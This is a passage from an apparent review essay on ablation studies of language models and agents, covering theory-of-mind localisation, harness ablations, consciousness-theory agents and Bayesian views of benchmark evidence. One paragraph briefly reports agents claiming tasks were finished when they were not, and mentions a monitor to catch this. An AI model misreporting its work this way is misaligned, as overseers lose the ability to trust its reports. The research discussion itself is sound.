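Regressions of this kind normally give estimates in log-odds rather than percentage points, and on that scale a fall of 0.25 would take a model from 70% to about 64.5%. Ablating the selected units lowered the scores by 0.25, which was 0.06 more than the control ablation did, so the control must have lowered them by about 0.19, enough to take the same model from 70% to about 66%. The choice of units therefore accounts for only about a quarter of the loss, or between one and two percentage points in this example.

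The evidence that general language ability survived is also weak. The interval for the loss in language extends to 0.35, so the data are compatible with a loss as large as the one in theory of mind. The study used only two language benchmarks, too few to measure the loss precisely.

The separate localisers gave uneven results. Ablating the selected units did more damage than the control mainly when Tsvilodub and colleagues had chosen them with false-belief stories or economic games. The localiser based on communication did not produce the predicted effect, even though one would expect it to matter most for pragmatics. They call this result puzzling.

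The researchers also tested other abilities, including entity tracking, in which a model has to keep up with changes to the things described in a text without needing to consider anybody's beliefs. Zeroing the selected units hurt entity tracking about as much as theory of mind and pragmatics, but affected other tasks, such as analogies, less consistently. To answer a question about Maxi, a model must follow the chocolate from one cupboard to the other, so removing units that do only this would lower its theory-of-mind score. The experiment gives modest support to the idea that theory of mind and pragmatics share some machinery, but that machinery may not be specifically social.

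### Choosing parts by their effect on the answer

Instead of using a localiser, researchers can select parts by their estimated effect on the answer, as Kum and colleagues did for coding.

Wu, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Sensitivity Meets Sparsity*, did this for single weights in models from the Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek families. They scored each weight by its average squared gradient on theory-of-mind stories:

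F = (1/n) Σ g²

Here g is the weight's gradient on one story, and n is the number of stories. They took the highest-scoring weights and, like Kum and colleagues, left out those that also mattered for ordinary text. They then replaced each remaining weight with the average of the other weights in its grid. In Llama-3-8B, this changed at most three weights in 100,000.

The average score on eight types of story, modelled on Kosinski's, fell from 61.7% to 49.0% in Llama-3-8B and from 66.9% to 43.4% in Qwen2.5-7B. Altering the same number of randomly chosen weights had virtually no effect. The losses were large for such small changes, but Wu and colleagues somewhat overstate them, because for each model they tried about 25 different numbers of weights and reported the one that hurt theory of mind most.

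A larger problem is that most of the altered models also became worse at repeating a passage word for word, especially a long one, and at a general exam covering 57 subjects. The changes within theory of mind were also inconsistent. Llama-3-8B went from 66% to 32% on stories where Sam hasn't looked in the bag, which are the classic test of theory of mind, and from 42% to 50% on stories where she has. The version fine-tuned to follow instructions did the reverse. It improved from 87.5% to 96% on the classic test but fell from 41% to 17% on the other stories, which lowered its average.

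Wu and colleagues traced the damage to the way these models represent word order. Before an attention head compares two tokens, the model rotates the lists of numbers that represent them by an angle that depends on each token's position. The selected weights were concentrated where this positional signal is strongest, and altering them disrupted the signal. The researchers found no such weights in Jamba, which doesn't use this method, and its average score rose slightly, from 61.8% to 63.4%.

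Losing track of word order is a simpler explanation for the results than a change in the model's internal "beliefs", and it fits them better. A model with this problem will struggle with a story in which an object is in one place and then another, just as it will struggle to repeat a passage. On this explanation, the weights matter for theory of mind only because they support processing that other tasks also need. When the study appeared in a journal in August 2025, Stevens Institute of Technology, where two of the study's researchers work, presented the findings as an account of how models form internal "beliefs".

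Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, selected neurons in six larger models, with between 24 billion and 123 billion parameters. They used 46 tasks built from pairs of nearly identical questions with different answers. After "Ali just won the competition", for example, Ali feels joyful, and after "Ali just lost the competition" he feels sad. They scored each neuron by

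(activation on the original − activation on the altered version) × gradient

so a neuron ranks highly only if it distinguishes the two versions and the answer depends on it. They took the top 0.1% of neurons for one task, replaced their activations during a different task with those from that task's altered version, and measured the loss in accuracy.

| Neurons selected for | Loss on other tasks of the same kind (points) | Loss on tasks of other kinds (points) |
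|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, logic and code | 32.0 | 3.0 |
| Language | 20.4 | 0.5 |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0 | 4.1 |
| Social reasoning | 7.9 | 2.0 |

Like Li and Subramani's comparison between tasks, this is a harder test than a random control. Three of the four abilities passed it. For the fourth, social reasoning, the difference was in the same direction but smaller and not statistically significant (p = 0.074).

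Part of the 7.9 points also comes from the method, because the replacement activations push the model towards the wrong answer. When Han and colleagues compared methods in Qwen2.5-32B, scores on social tasks fell by 5.6 points with these replacements, but only 1.9 with mean ablation and 1.5 with zeroing.

The study's nine social tasks are mostly about emotions, relationships and good behaviour. One tests beliefs, but only whether someone who sees a candle in a bakery believes the candle is there. None has a character who, like Maxi, misses a change. The study is therefore better evidence about how models handle social situations in general than about whether they can keep track of a false belief.

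### No clean failure so far

Jamaa's null result and Tsvilodub's positive one do not necessarily conflict. Both teams zeroed up to 1% of the units, taken from the output of each layer. The extra loss that Tsvilodub and colleagues found was so small that Jamaa and colleagues, who compared 11 models on one benchmark at a time, could easily have missed it. Tsvilodub's team could detect small differences much more easily because they combined results from 20 models, eight localisers and about 20 datasets per model. They also used ten times as many stories per condition to choose their units. Tsvilodub's team scored models by the probability of each answer, whereas Jamaa's team had the models write their answers out, so any damage to a model's ability to follow the instructions would have made the comparison less clear.

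Tsvilodub's team didn't report results for ablating units selected by an arithmetic localiser, the comparison that had caused the most trouble for Jamaa's team. If ablating those units lowered theory-of-mind scores as much as ablating the units chosen for theory of mind, even the small extra loss would no longer count as evidence of machinery for social reasoning.

None of these experiments removed theory of mind while leaving other abilities intact. Ablating the localised units lowered scores only slightly more than ablating control units did, and sometimes no more. Altering the weights that Wu's team selected had a larger effect than altering random weights, but theory of mind didn't collapse and other abilities suffered. Ablating Han's social neurons did little harm to performance on either social tasks or other kinds of task.

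This doesn't show that the models lack theory of mind. Sahin found that one Qwen model uses the same heads to follow Maxi's false belief and an old bus timetable. If a model shares heads in this way, an ablation that destroyed its grasp of false beliefs would also destroy its grasp of outdated timetables. Theory of mind couldn't fail on its own in such a model, but a broader ability to keep an old description separate from the present facts might. Researchers could test this by ablating those heads and checking whether the model fails on both false beliefs and outdated photographs but can still answer simpler questions about the same stories.

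Such a model would differ from people, whose brains respond differently to the two kinds of story. But it could still predict correctly where Maxi will look, and a general method isn't worse because it also works on timetables. OLMo 2's trouble with the word "thinks" is a more serious objection to crediting it with theory of mind, because it makes the model answer wrongly about what people believe.

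## What does removing a part from a purpose-built agent show?

Researchers who ablate a language model first have to find the parts that matter, and that search caused much of the trouble with the theory-of-mind experiments. People who design an agent, a system that takes a series of actions in an environment, can skip this search. If they gave the agent a memory, they know where it is, what feeds into it and what reads from it, so they can remove all of it and nothing else.

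Someone who knows a purpose-built agent's wiring can often predict the result of an ablation without running it, and a result that the wiring guarantees is weak evidence of what the agent has learned.

### A lesion that removed confidence

In *Can We Test Consciousness Theories on AI?*, Phua (2025) built small agents based on two theories of consciousness. Global workspace theory holds that information becomes conscious when the brain broadcasts it to many specialised processes at once, so Phua gave the agents a workspace of four memory slots that the rest of the system could read. Higher-order theories hold that a state is conscious only if the system represents itself as being in that state, so Phua gave some agents a self-model, a module that summarises the agent's internal state and intended actions but receives no input from the outside world.

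The agents operated in a small grid and learned by imitating a program that solved every task. For the main comparisons, Phua trained 20 agents of each kind from different random starting points. In one task, the agent had to identify which of two types of faint cue had briefly appeared. On half the trials, it also rated its confidence between 0 and 1. A rating above 0.5 counted as a bet, which won a point if the answer was right and lost one if it was wrong.

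Phua then tested the same trained agents again with the self-model's output replaced by zeros.

| | Self-model intact | Self-model removed |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 88.5% | 88.2% |
| Chance that confidence is higher on a right answer than on a wrong one | 0.92 | 0.50 |

Without the self-model, all 20 agents answered as well as before, but their confidence stayed near 0.54 whether they were right or wrong. Phua compares this to blindsight, in which people with brain damage respond correctly to things they say they can't see. Judged by scores alone, this result is among the clearest failures in this literature.

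### What the wiring guarantees

In these agents, the output that states confidence reads only from the self-model. Once the self-model sends nothing but zeros, that output receives the same input on every trial and has to give the same answer:

confidence = f(0) = a constant

A constant is the same for right and wrong answers, and the measure counts a tie as half, so the score is exactly 0.50. The output that chooses actions takes its input directly from the workspace and none from the self-model, so the lesion couldn't have made the answers worse. Phua wired the agents this way to keep the two abilities separate, but it means the right-hand column would have looked much the same if the self-model had learned nothing.

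The agents had to learn to predict their own mistakes, so the wiring doesn't guarantee the 0.92. Phua did help them directly, by training the confidence output on whether each intended answer was correct. The self-model took in 89 numbers, but the summary it used for these predictions varied in only about two independent ways.

That result doesn't show that good confidence judgements require a self-model. A standard statistical compression, which wasn't trained to spot mistakes, was only about 5% worse than the self-model at predicting whether the agent would be right. Much of the necessary information was evidently available elsewhere in the agent. An agent trained with its confidence output connected directly to the workspace might therefore judge itself well without a self-model. Building such an agent would test the higher-order prediction better than cutting the only connection to the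 confidence output.

The result is a single dissociation, although Phua also calls it a double one. A double dissociation would also need a lesion that ruined the answers and spared the confidence judgements. Removing the workspace didn't do this, because it reduced the confidence measure to chance as well (0.492).

### Fewer slots, or none

In another task, the agents saw two cues and had to report both after a delay. Phua routed the cues only through the workspace, then reduced the number of slots. Phua scored the reports and also trained a simple classifier to read a cue from the agent's internal activity while the agent was unable to report it. The last column of the table shows how much higher the classifier scored with real labels than with shuffled ones, in five agents.

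| Slots available | Both cues reported correctly | Classifier's advantage over shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 99.5% | about 0.51 |
| 2 | 28.1% | about 0.51 |
| 0 | 0% | about −0.12 |

Phua emphasises that the classifier did equally well with one to four slots and failed only with none. This resembles the "ignition" of global workspace theory, in which information either reaches the whole brain or fades. The agents' own reports don't fit this pattern, since they had already dropped 71 percentage points with half the slots gone.

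The flat classifier scores are also weak evidence of a threshold. A perfect classifier scores 1 on this measure and a guessing one about 0.5, so an advantage of 0.51 is already the maximum and can't reveal a partial loss. Telling cues apart takes very little storage, and a single slot holds 16 numbers. The total failure with no slots follows from the agent's design, because the cues had no other route through it.

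The wiring didn't determine the 28.1% result. Phua found that distractions pushed a cue out of the workspace sooner when there were fewer slots, so two slots might not be enough for two cues. The agents had also trained with all four slots, so part of the loss may come from testing them in a state they had never encountered.

The most useful ablation in the study revealed something about the agents' robustness to noise that the circuit diagram could not have shown. Phua added random noise to the workspace. In agents without a self-model, noise of about 4% of the signal's strength lowered accuracy from 100% to 75%. Agents with a self-model stayed above 80% even when the noise was half as strong as the signal. They also stayed robust when Phua switched the self-model off and let the actions depend directly on the workspace. This counts against the obvious explanation, that the self-model's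 compression filters out noise. Something else about how these agents were built or trained must protect them.

Phua writes that "our agents are not conscious" and describes them as working versions of mechanisms that theories of consciousness propose. An agent can pass a test derived from such a theory because its designer built in the mechanism that the test detects.

### Taking parts out of a harness

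In an agent built around a language model, engineers wrote the harness (the software around the model), so they can remove its parts precisely. But nobody designed the model's internal workings, so it is harder to predict how the model will behave without those parts.

Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Trace-to-Architecture*, removed parts from an agent built around DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. Its tasks came from ScienceWorld, a text simulation in which the agent carries out school science experiments, such as mixing paints or growing plants. Three parts of the harness could come out separately:

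- skill cards, which are notes on facts and procedures that the harness adds to the prompt when they seem relevant
- action checks, which block certain mistakes before the agent can make them
- a memory of what the agent has already seen and done in the current task.

| Parts removed | Average score on 241 tasks |
|---|---|
| None | 85.2 |
| Any one | 65.0 to 70.9 |
| Any two | 46.5 to 57.4 |
| All three | 37.7 |

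The three single removals lowered the agent's score by 20.2, 14.8 and 14.3 points, a total of 49.3. Removing everything at once lowered it by 47.5, roughly the same amount, so there is little sign of one part compensating for the loss of another, as the backup heads do in GPT-2. Wang and colleagues ran each ablated version only once, but three runs of the full agent had a standard deviation of 0.6 points, so chance is unlikely to explain losses this large.

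They also counted the errors each part was meant to prevent. Without the cards, the number of tasks with a factual or wrong-answer error rose from 4 to 28. Without the memory, tasks in which the agent kept repeating an observation rose from 14 to 48. Without the checks, tasks in which the agent committed itself to an object too early or wrongly rose from 0 to 30. The checks block exactly those actions, so the 0 was guaranteed, but the 30 shows how often the model makes this mistake when nothing stops it. In 12 of the 16 tasks that newly ended in disaster without the checks, the disaster came at the action the checks would have blocked.

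This is good evidence that each part did its job, but weaker evidence that the jobs are separate, because the published counts cover only the error each part was meant to prevent. They don't show whether removing the memory also led to more factual errors.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Simple Agentic Memory for Generalist Robot Policies*, compared the effects of removing parts across tasks, using simulated robots. Their harness keeps separate records of, for example, the route a robot has seen demonstrated and the number of repetitions it has completed. Removing the route record lowered success by 68 points on the two tasks that use it, and removing the count lowered success by 62 points on a task that depends on counting. Other tasks hardly changed, so this is a textbook double dissociation in a system that does have separate modules. On tasks where the harness kept a route record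 but never consulted it, removing the record changed success by only 0.7 points, which is reassuring about the experiment but unsurprising, since the record was unused.

### Removing more than one thing at a time

Deleting a single component may change several things at once. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, points out that deleting a skill from a prompt also makes the prompt shorter. When Wang and colleagues switched off the skill cards, they removed the advice and also shortened the prompt. A matched control would replace the cards with irrelevant ones of the same length.

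Jarmak adds that an agent can't benefit from a component it never uses. One task in Jarmak's benchmark seemed ideal for testing a search tool, but the agent worked for 41 turns without calling it. Including such tasks dilutes the measured effect of the tool, so researchers should record how often the agent uses a part before they compare scores. The result also depends on the rest of the harness. If search helps only because another component summarises what it finds, removing search measures only its value with the summariser present.

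Ablation tests can show that several parts of an agent matter without showing which matters most. *YouRA* (2026) describes a research agent whose scores fell reliably when its designers removed any one of four components, including its tools and its stored record of the project, but the tests could not establish how the four ranked in importance.

Marsden, Collecutt and Marsden (2026), in *Where Reliability Lives*, met a harder version of this problem. They built a simulated mining settlement with five inhabitants, each controlled by a rule-based program and not a language model. A gate in each program decided which observations would become lasting beliefs. Over seven simulated days, removing the gate had these effects, averaged over three runs:

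| | Gate intact | Gate removed |
|---|---|---|
| Stored beliefs | 817 | 44,021 |
| Actions the world accepted | 16.7 | 5.7 |

The flooded agents also formed no beliefs about their own completed work, while the intact ones had formed 12 to 18 per run. The gate had filtered out old news, limited how much came in and admitted new beliefs, and removing it stopped all three at once. The result therefore doesn't show that the gate gives the agents their ability to act or to remember what they have done. Marsden and colleagues decline to credit any one function "inside the entangled collapse". They knew exactly which code they had removed but still couldn't tell why the agents failed. To find out, they would need to switch off each function separately.

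### The model or the whole agent

DeepSeek V4.1 Flash averaged 36.2 on ScienceWorld with a minimal prompt and 85.3 with the full harness that Wang and colleagues describe. Its weights were the same both times, so the higher score measures a capacity of the whole agent.

A score of 36 after the removal doesn't necessarily measure the model's own capacity. Some parts of a harness supply what the model lacks, such as a skill card containing a fact it doesn't know, while others only let the model use what it has. If the harness stops showing the model its earlier observations and the model then repeats one, the repetition isn't evidence of poor memory, because the model never received the information. Removing either kind of part could lower the score by 14 points, and the only way to tell which kind it was is to check the record of what the agent read and did.

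Removing parts of the harness shows what the agent depends on. Researchers can test what the model contributes by changing it and keeping everything else fixed. Marsden and colleagues did this by replacing all five rule-based programs with a language model and looking at which features of the settlement's behaviour changed.

The original inhabitants were more persistent than the language model. When someone else had reserved a resource, they tried to take it about 41 times per run, and the world's rules blocked every attempt. The language model tried between one and three times. In both cases, the settlement never accepted the same piece of work twice. Giving up after being blocked therefore depended on the inhabitants' minds, while the world's rules prevented duplicate work.

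An obvious objection is that the designers wrote those rules to prevent duplicates, so the protection was bound to survive. Marsden and colleagues reply that engineers also design databases to stay consistent, and it is still worth checking that they do under strain. In a further experiment, they planted a false belief that led the inhabitants to attempt 5,455 impossible actions, and the world blocked them all. Their reply is fair for the rules that were put under strain, but the rule against accepting false claims was not, because all 2,581 of the language model's claims to have finished a duty were true. No inhabitant tried to find a way around the rules either, as a more capable agent might.

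The distinction also affects claims about self-knowledge. Van Duijn and colleagues describe agents that reported tasks as finished when the state of the system showed otherwise. Designers can add a separate monitor that checks the system after each action and sends the agent back to work. The agent would then keep track of its own successes and failures, but this ability would belong to the agent as a whole, and removing the monitor would eliminate it without changing the model. The introspection experiments that revealed a hidden ability by suppressing another process instead tested what a model can detect inside itself.

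### Editing a single memory

Removing an agent's entire memory is a crude intervention. In November 2026, Yoshizawa and Kanai (2026), in *Functional Selves and AI Welfare*, proposed changing one item at a time. They want to know whether an agent has what they call a functional self, in which memories, beliefs and commitments that the agent treats as its own work together to guide what it does. They leave open whether such an agent would have any experiences. They propose four tests:

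1. Take an event or promise in the agent's records and attribute it to somebody else, leaving its content the same.
2. Remove or swap one particular memory.
3. Edit one entry in the agent's description of itself.
4. Remove one commitment that the agent took on earlier, then offer it choices in which keeping that commitment would be costly and nobody is telling it to.

In each case, only the decisions that depend on the edited item should change. Suppose an agent has a record of promising to check a colleague's figures every Friday. If the experimenter changes the record to attribute the promise to another agent, the first agent should stop setting aside time on Fridays but carry on with its other work. An agent that pursued goals without treating any history as its own should behave the same after the edit, since the figures need checking either way. The effect must also be larger than a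 change of wording or a general decline in performance could explain.

These tests require the same selectivity as a clean failure, but on a much smaller scale, so they are better suited to finding out what a memory does. They also avoid the mistake of relying on what the agent says. If an agent says it likes chocolate but never chooses it, its self-description isn't affecting its choices.

Passing would still be weaker evidence than it seems, because many agents keep their memories in text files that the harness pastes into the prompt. If the file contains the line "I promised to check the figures", a model that is good at following instructions may simply treat it as an instruction. Yoshizawa and Kanai expect many current agents with memory to pass the basic versions, and accept that their idea of a self adds nothing if instruction-following explains all the results. Of the four tests,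 the one that reassigns a promise has the best chance of ruling out that explanation, because it changes whose promise it is while keeping the wording nearly the same. A model might still have learned to react to the word "I", so Yoshizawa and Kanai propose varying the names and pronouns.

A null result could also mislead. An agent's commitment may be stored in a file, in the current conversation and, after further training, in the model's weights. Deleting it from the file might then change nothing, even though the agent relies on it, just as removing one of two identical circuits leaves a model's answers intact. Experimenters would have to find any other copies before concluding that the agent doesn't use a memory.

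Yoshizawa and Kanai have not yet run the tests. They recommend making the edits reversible where possible, because they think an agent that passed convincingly might have interests that the edits could harm.

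## Which kind of evidence should count for more?

If a student does well in an algebra exam, we conclude that she can do algebra, but many researchers want more evidence when a language model gets the same mark. *A Bayesian epistemology for LLM evaluation*, the abstract of a talk for the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, defends treating the two differently. It argues that behaviour is weaker evidence of how language models work than of how people think, because we know much less about how a model might be getting its answers. Hughes (2026), in *MQ Philosophy WIP*, announced a seminar on a similar framework by Raphaël Millière and Jennifer Hu. The framework starts from a model and a group of people who all do well on the same test.

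### Why the same mark can mean less

Bayesian reasoning starts with a probability for each strategy the system might be using, then asks how likely the test result would be under each one. It must also allow for auxiliary factors, which affect the score but aren't part of the ability being tested. For people, decades of psychology, neuroscience and evolutionary biology have narrowed down the likely strategies, and auxiliary factors such as attention, motivation and working memory are familiar. We know little about which strategies training produces in language models, or how much the prompt's format or the splitting of words into tokens affects their scores.

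Some made-up numbers show why this matters. Suppose that a person who can do algebra passes the exam with probability 0.95. Most people who can't do algebra have to guess, and pass one time in ten. But one in twenty of them has memorised answers to similar questions and passes nine times in ten. The chance that someone without the ability passes is then

0.95 × 0.10 + 0.05 × 0.90 = 0.14

If we gave her a 50% chance of having the ability before the test, a pass raises that to 0.95/(0.95 + 0.14), or 87%.

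A language model without the ability may have seen thousands of similar problems in training, so it may never need to guess. If it always has some shortcut that passes with probability 0.90, a pass raises the probability of the ability only to

0.95/(0.95 + 0.90) ≈ 51%

If we don't know whether such shortcuts are as rare as in people or universal, the answer could be anywhere between 51% and 87%.

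Factors other than the ability being tested make failures harder to interpret too. Suppose a model fails 90% of the time without the ability and 5% of the time with it. A failure is then 18 times as likely if the model lacks the ability. Now suppose there is a 30% chance that the answer format confuses the model, in which case it fails 90% of the time even if it has the ability. A model with the ability then fails with probability 0.7 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.90 = 0.305, so a failure is only about 3 times as likely if the model lacks the ability.

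### What an ablation adds

Suppose the model has passed, which leaves the probability that it has the capacity at 51%, and researchers then find a clean failure. The new probability depends on how often models with the capacity and models without it would fail this way.

| Evidence | Probability if the model has the capacity | Probability if it has a shortcut | Probability of the capacity afterwards |
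|---|---|---|---|
| A pass | 0.95 | 0.90 | 51% |
| A pass, then a clean failure that shortcuts rarely produce | 0.6 | 0.1 | 86% |
| A pass, then a clean failure that shortcuts often produce | 0.6 | 0.5 | 56% |

(In the last two rows, the middle columns give the probability of the clean failure.)

Multiplying 0.95/0.90 by 0.6/0.1 gives odds of about 6.3 to 1 for the second row. The odds for the third row are only about 1.3 to 1. The difference comes entirely from how often shortcuts fail cleanly. There is reason to think they often do, since a simple rule can depend on a few parts that nothing else needs.

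Nobody seems to have measured that probability. Researchers could estimate it by training models to rely on a known shortcut, ablating them and counting the clean failures. Until they do, the ICML argument also counts against ablations, because if we know little about a model's strategies, we also know little about how a capacity or a shortcut would be spread across its parts.

Multiplying the ratios assumes that the two results are independent once we know whether the model has the capacity or the shortcut. Among models with the capacity, for example, those that pass must be no more likely to show a clean failure than those that don't pass. This assumption can't be quite right, because a score has to be high before it can collapse. If only models that pass can fail cleanly, the second row becomes 0.6/(0.6 + 0.1), which is still 86%.

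Assuming independence can cause a larger error when there are several results. Three clean failures at 6 to 1 each would favour the capacity by 216 to 1 if they were independent. But if the researchers scored all three on the same benchmark, a single cue in its wording might explain all of them, in which case the second and third would add almost no evidence.

A model may also have both a capacity and a shortcut. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, argue that memorised fragments, rough rules and general methods can coexist in one model, so researchers should ask which of them the model uses for a given task. Ablating only the shortcut in such a model might barely change its score.

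The ICML argument favours mechanistic evidence, meaning any evidence about a model's internal workings. Some of this evidence is more informative than an ablation. Beckmann and Queloz describe how researchers at Anthropic found a pattern of activity in Claude 3 Sonnet that responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in pictures, but at most weakly to other bridges. When the researchers forced the pattern to ten times its normal maximum and asked Claude about its physical form, Claude answered that it was the Golden Gate Bridge. A shortcut tied to one phrase would be unlikely to pass all these checks. Removing the pattern and finding that Claude talked less about the bridge would have been weaker evidence, because many other kinds of damage could have the same effect.

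### Could a better benchmark settle it?

In *Beyond Behavior*, Konigsberg (2026) argues that no benchmark, however well designed, can establish that a system reasons or understands. The tester sees only the output, such as a correct answer, and different mechanisms can produce the same output. Some break the problem into parts and reason about them, while others retrieve a stored answer or follow a cue. The tester can't tell from the output which one was at work.

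Konigsberg traces the problem to Alan Turing, who proposed in 1950 replacing the question of whether machines think with a test of how they behave. Behaviourists had similarly restricted psychology in the early twentieth century by accepting only observable behaviour as scientific evidence. Konigsberg argues that psychology could explain language and problem-solving only after it dropped this restriction in the late 1950s. He also points out that developers train chatbots to give answers that human raters prefer, which tend to be ones that seem thoughtful. This training makes a model look able whether or not it is, which would raise the 0.90 in the example above.

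Konigsberg is right that a finite list of outputs never logically proves which mechanism produced it, but each well-chosen question makes some mechanisms less plausible. His own examples show how much outputs can reveal. In one, researchers added an irrelevant sentence to school maths problems, like a remark about books on a shelf in a question about the price of apples. The scores of GPT-3.5 and other models fell, in some conditions by more than 20 points. In another, Roger Shepard and Jacqueline Metzler showed people two drawings of block structures and asked whether they were the same object. People took about one second longer for every 60 degrees between the two orientations, which suggests that they were mentally rotating one of the objects.

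Konigsberg treats both results as evidence about process that goes beyond the behavioural approach, but the researchers never looked inside the system. They varied the questions so that different mechanisms would produce different answers or response times. His argument therefore works against a benchmark that only counts right answers to ordinary questions, but not against every test scored on behaviour.

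The same logic applies to ablations. After disabling a part, researchers still see only outputs, and several mechanisms could produce the same pattern of failures. Konigsberg lists several sources of indirect evidence, including disabling components, altering questions, testing whether a skill carries over to new domains, and recording how an ability develops during training. He doesn't claim that any one of them is decisive.

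He has a better reply to engineers who say they only need a system to work. He agrees that its outputs are enough evidence if they will use it only in the conditions they tested. But if they want to know how it will perform in unfamiliar conditions, they need some idea of how it gets its answers, because a system that uses a general method will fail in different conditions from one that relies on stored examples.

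### Looking inside needs behaviour too

Friedman and Duede (2026) argue the opposite in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*. They criticise attempts to find beliefs, desires and intentions inside language models because they think the evidence is too coarse to tell similar mental states apart. These attempts mainly use probing, in which researchers train a small classifier to read some property from a model's activations.

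They illustrate this with the difference between believing something and merely accepting it. A defence lawyer may accept that her client is innocent and plan the case around it, yet not believe it. Both states lead to much the same behaviour in court. To tell them apart, we would have to see what she does when the practical stakes change, for instance whether she would leave the client alone with her savings. A classifier that finds a signal for "true" in a model's activations during one task can't show which state it has found.

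They borrow a second example from the neuroscientist John Krakauer and colleagues. Weakly electric fish find objects in the dark by sensing distortions in their own electric field, and they adjust that field when another fish's signal interferes. Researchers had studied this response by applying signals to the whole fish. They didn't realise until they watched the fish hunt that prey produce signals in a small area, while signals across the whole body come mainly from other fish. When they applied signals to a small area, they discovered a filtering mechanism that they would otherwise have missed.

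Ablation researchers could make a similar mistake. If they had ablated OLMo 2 and scored only the false-belief questions, they might have credited the parts responsible for its 98% accuracy with theory of mind. But some of those parts may only have produced its bias towards the old location.

Friedman and Duede want researchers to vary a model's prompts, tools, training and conversation length, and observe what changes. In a study they describe, Geng and colleagues asked models questions such as whether governments should ban single-use plastics, then checked whether the models chose disposable or reusable utensils. After the models read or debated more on the subject, both their stated views and their choices shifted. Anyone deciding how far to trust a model in a long conversation can use that result without knowing whether the model has beliefs.

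They also recommend severe tests, an idea from the philosopher Deborah Mayo. A test is severe if a system without the capacity would almost certainly fail it. If a shortcut would pass with probability 0.05 instead of 0.90, a single pass gives

0.95/(0.95 + 0.05) = 95%

This is more than the ordinary pass and the more favourable clean failure gave together. A severe test can therefore be better evidence than an ablation, but testers have to know that it is severe. To know that, they need to know which shortcuts a model might have, and according to the ICML argument we mostly don't know this. Friedman and Duede offer no general solution. They accept that conclusions will hold only for the contexts researchers have tested, and they regard this slow progress as appropriate caution.

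If a model solves a previously unsolved mathematical problem, that is strong evidence that it didn't remember the answer, even if we know little else about the model. For more ordinary abilities, testers have to rule out other explanations one at a time, and looking inside the model can suggest which to test next. For example, researchers found a patchwork of number rules in language models, which suggests testing the models on longer sums.

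### Does a pass count for nothing?

Some critics of benchmarks fear that people see minds everywhere, and would rather ignore good behaviour unless there is a theoretical reason to take it seriously. Rushing (2024), in *AI Safety Collides with the Overattribution Bias*, attributes a rule of this kind to the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, and shows that it has an absurd consequence. (This is Bruce Rushing, not the Rushing who studied self-repair.)

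Let H mean that a system has some cognitive ability, E that it passes a test, and A that it has a feature that theory links to the ability. For understanding language, A might be symbol grounding, a connection between words and the things they refer to. Rushing states the rule as four conditions, in which ¬ means "not":

- P(H | E) = P(H). A pass alone is no evidence of the ability.
- P(H | E, A) > P(H | A). A pass does count if the feature is present.
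- P(H | ¬E, ¬A) < P(H | ¬A). A failure counts against the ability if the feature is absent.
- P(H | E, A) > P(H | E). The feature makes a pass more convincing.

Together, the conditions imply that P(A | ¬E) > P(A | E), so a system that fails the test is more likely to have the ability than one that passes, even though each condition sounds reasonable on its own.

| | Feature present | Feature absent |
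|---|---|---|
| Passes | 80% | 20% |
| Fails | 60% | 10% |

Suppose also that the ability has a probability of 40% before the test. The first condition means that it must still be 40% after a pass, and also after a failure. If a is the probability of the feature after a pass, and b its probability after a failure, then

0.8a + 0.2(1 − a) = 0.4, so a ≈ 0.33

0.6b + 0.1(1 − b) = 0.4, so b = 0.60

A pass makes the ability more likely whether or not the feature is present. The overall probability can stay at 40% only if a pass also makes the feature less likely. By this reasoning, a failure makes the feature more likely, so a dustbin's failure to answer a question would be evidence that it has symbol grounding.

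A more cautious critic might count a pass as very weak evidence rather than none. Rushing replies that this usually leads to the same absurdity, and that the critic can avoid it only by assuming that nearly everything passes, which would make sophisticated behaviour commonplace.

The second possibility isn't absurd for an old benchmark. In the example at the start of this section, a pass raised the probability of the capacity only from 50% to 51%, because the model already had a 92.5% chance of passing. It would be strange to expect such a high pass rate from objects in general, but many language models do pass old benchmarks. A failure would still be informative, since it would lower the probability to 33%. Rushing's proof refutes the blanket rule that behaviour doesn't count, but it is compatible with judging a particular test too easy to pass.

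His own advice is to ask how each plausible theory would explain the behaviour, and to weigh the theories by how likely they are. If a system does something that a favoured theory of cognition rules out, we should become less confident in the theory. This also applies to theories about shortcuts. Someone who thinks a model only matches patterns should say in advance which problems it will fail, and take the result seriously if the model solves them.

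### How good is the internal evidence?

Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, agree with Konigsberg that two models can behave identically and work quite differently. But they argue that evidence from inside a model should count as evaluation only if it meets three standards. A claim about a mechanism should be falsifiable, meaning that some experiment could prove it wrong. It should be reproducible, meaning that other runs and slightly different data lead to the same mechanism, and predictive, meaning that it can be used to predict how the model will behave on new inputs.

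They rated four families of methods, and none met all three standards.

| Method | What it does | Falsifiable | Reproducible | Predictive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoders | Train a second network to split activations into simpler features | Maybe | No | Maybe |
| Concept bottleneck models | Make a model reach its answer through concepts that people have labelled | Yes | Maybe | No |
| Attention | Shows which tokens the model draws on | No | No | No |
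| Probing | Trains a classifier to read a property from activations | Maybe | Yes | Maybe |

These ratings are a position paper's judgements, not measurements, and they don't cover ablation. By the same standards, an ablation claim is falsifiable if researchers say before the experiment which scores should fall. The reproducibility of ablation results varies. Kum and colleagues found mostly the same weights when they repeated their search with new text, but the size of an ablation's effect can depend heavily on what replaces the removed part. Ablation is weakest on prediction, because it shows how a model behaves without a part it normally has.

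Lee and colleagues illustrate the problem with a model that translates English into Spanish, where "the doctor" has to be masculine or feminine. In their toy training data, every doctor is a man and every man is a doctor. They imagine a neuron that makes the model choose the masculine form. It may be responding to the profession, which would be a bias, or to the person's sex, which would not. Zeroing the neuron would have the same effect in both cases if the researchers used sentences like those in the training data. To tell the cases apart, they would have to give the model a sentence about a woman who is a doctor. They would think of this behavioural test only because they had found the neuron.

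Internal evidence can also show that a model doesn't use a shortcut its benchmark contains. Lee and colleagues cite a study by Srikanth and Rudinger of models that judge whether one sentence implies another. The training data allowed the models to guess the answer from one of the sentences alone, but they did not necessarily do so when they had both. A flaw in a benchmark is a reason to doubt high scores, but it doesn't prove that every high score is misleading.

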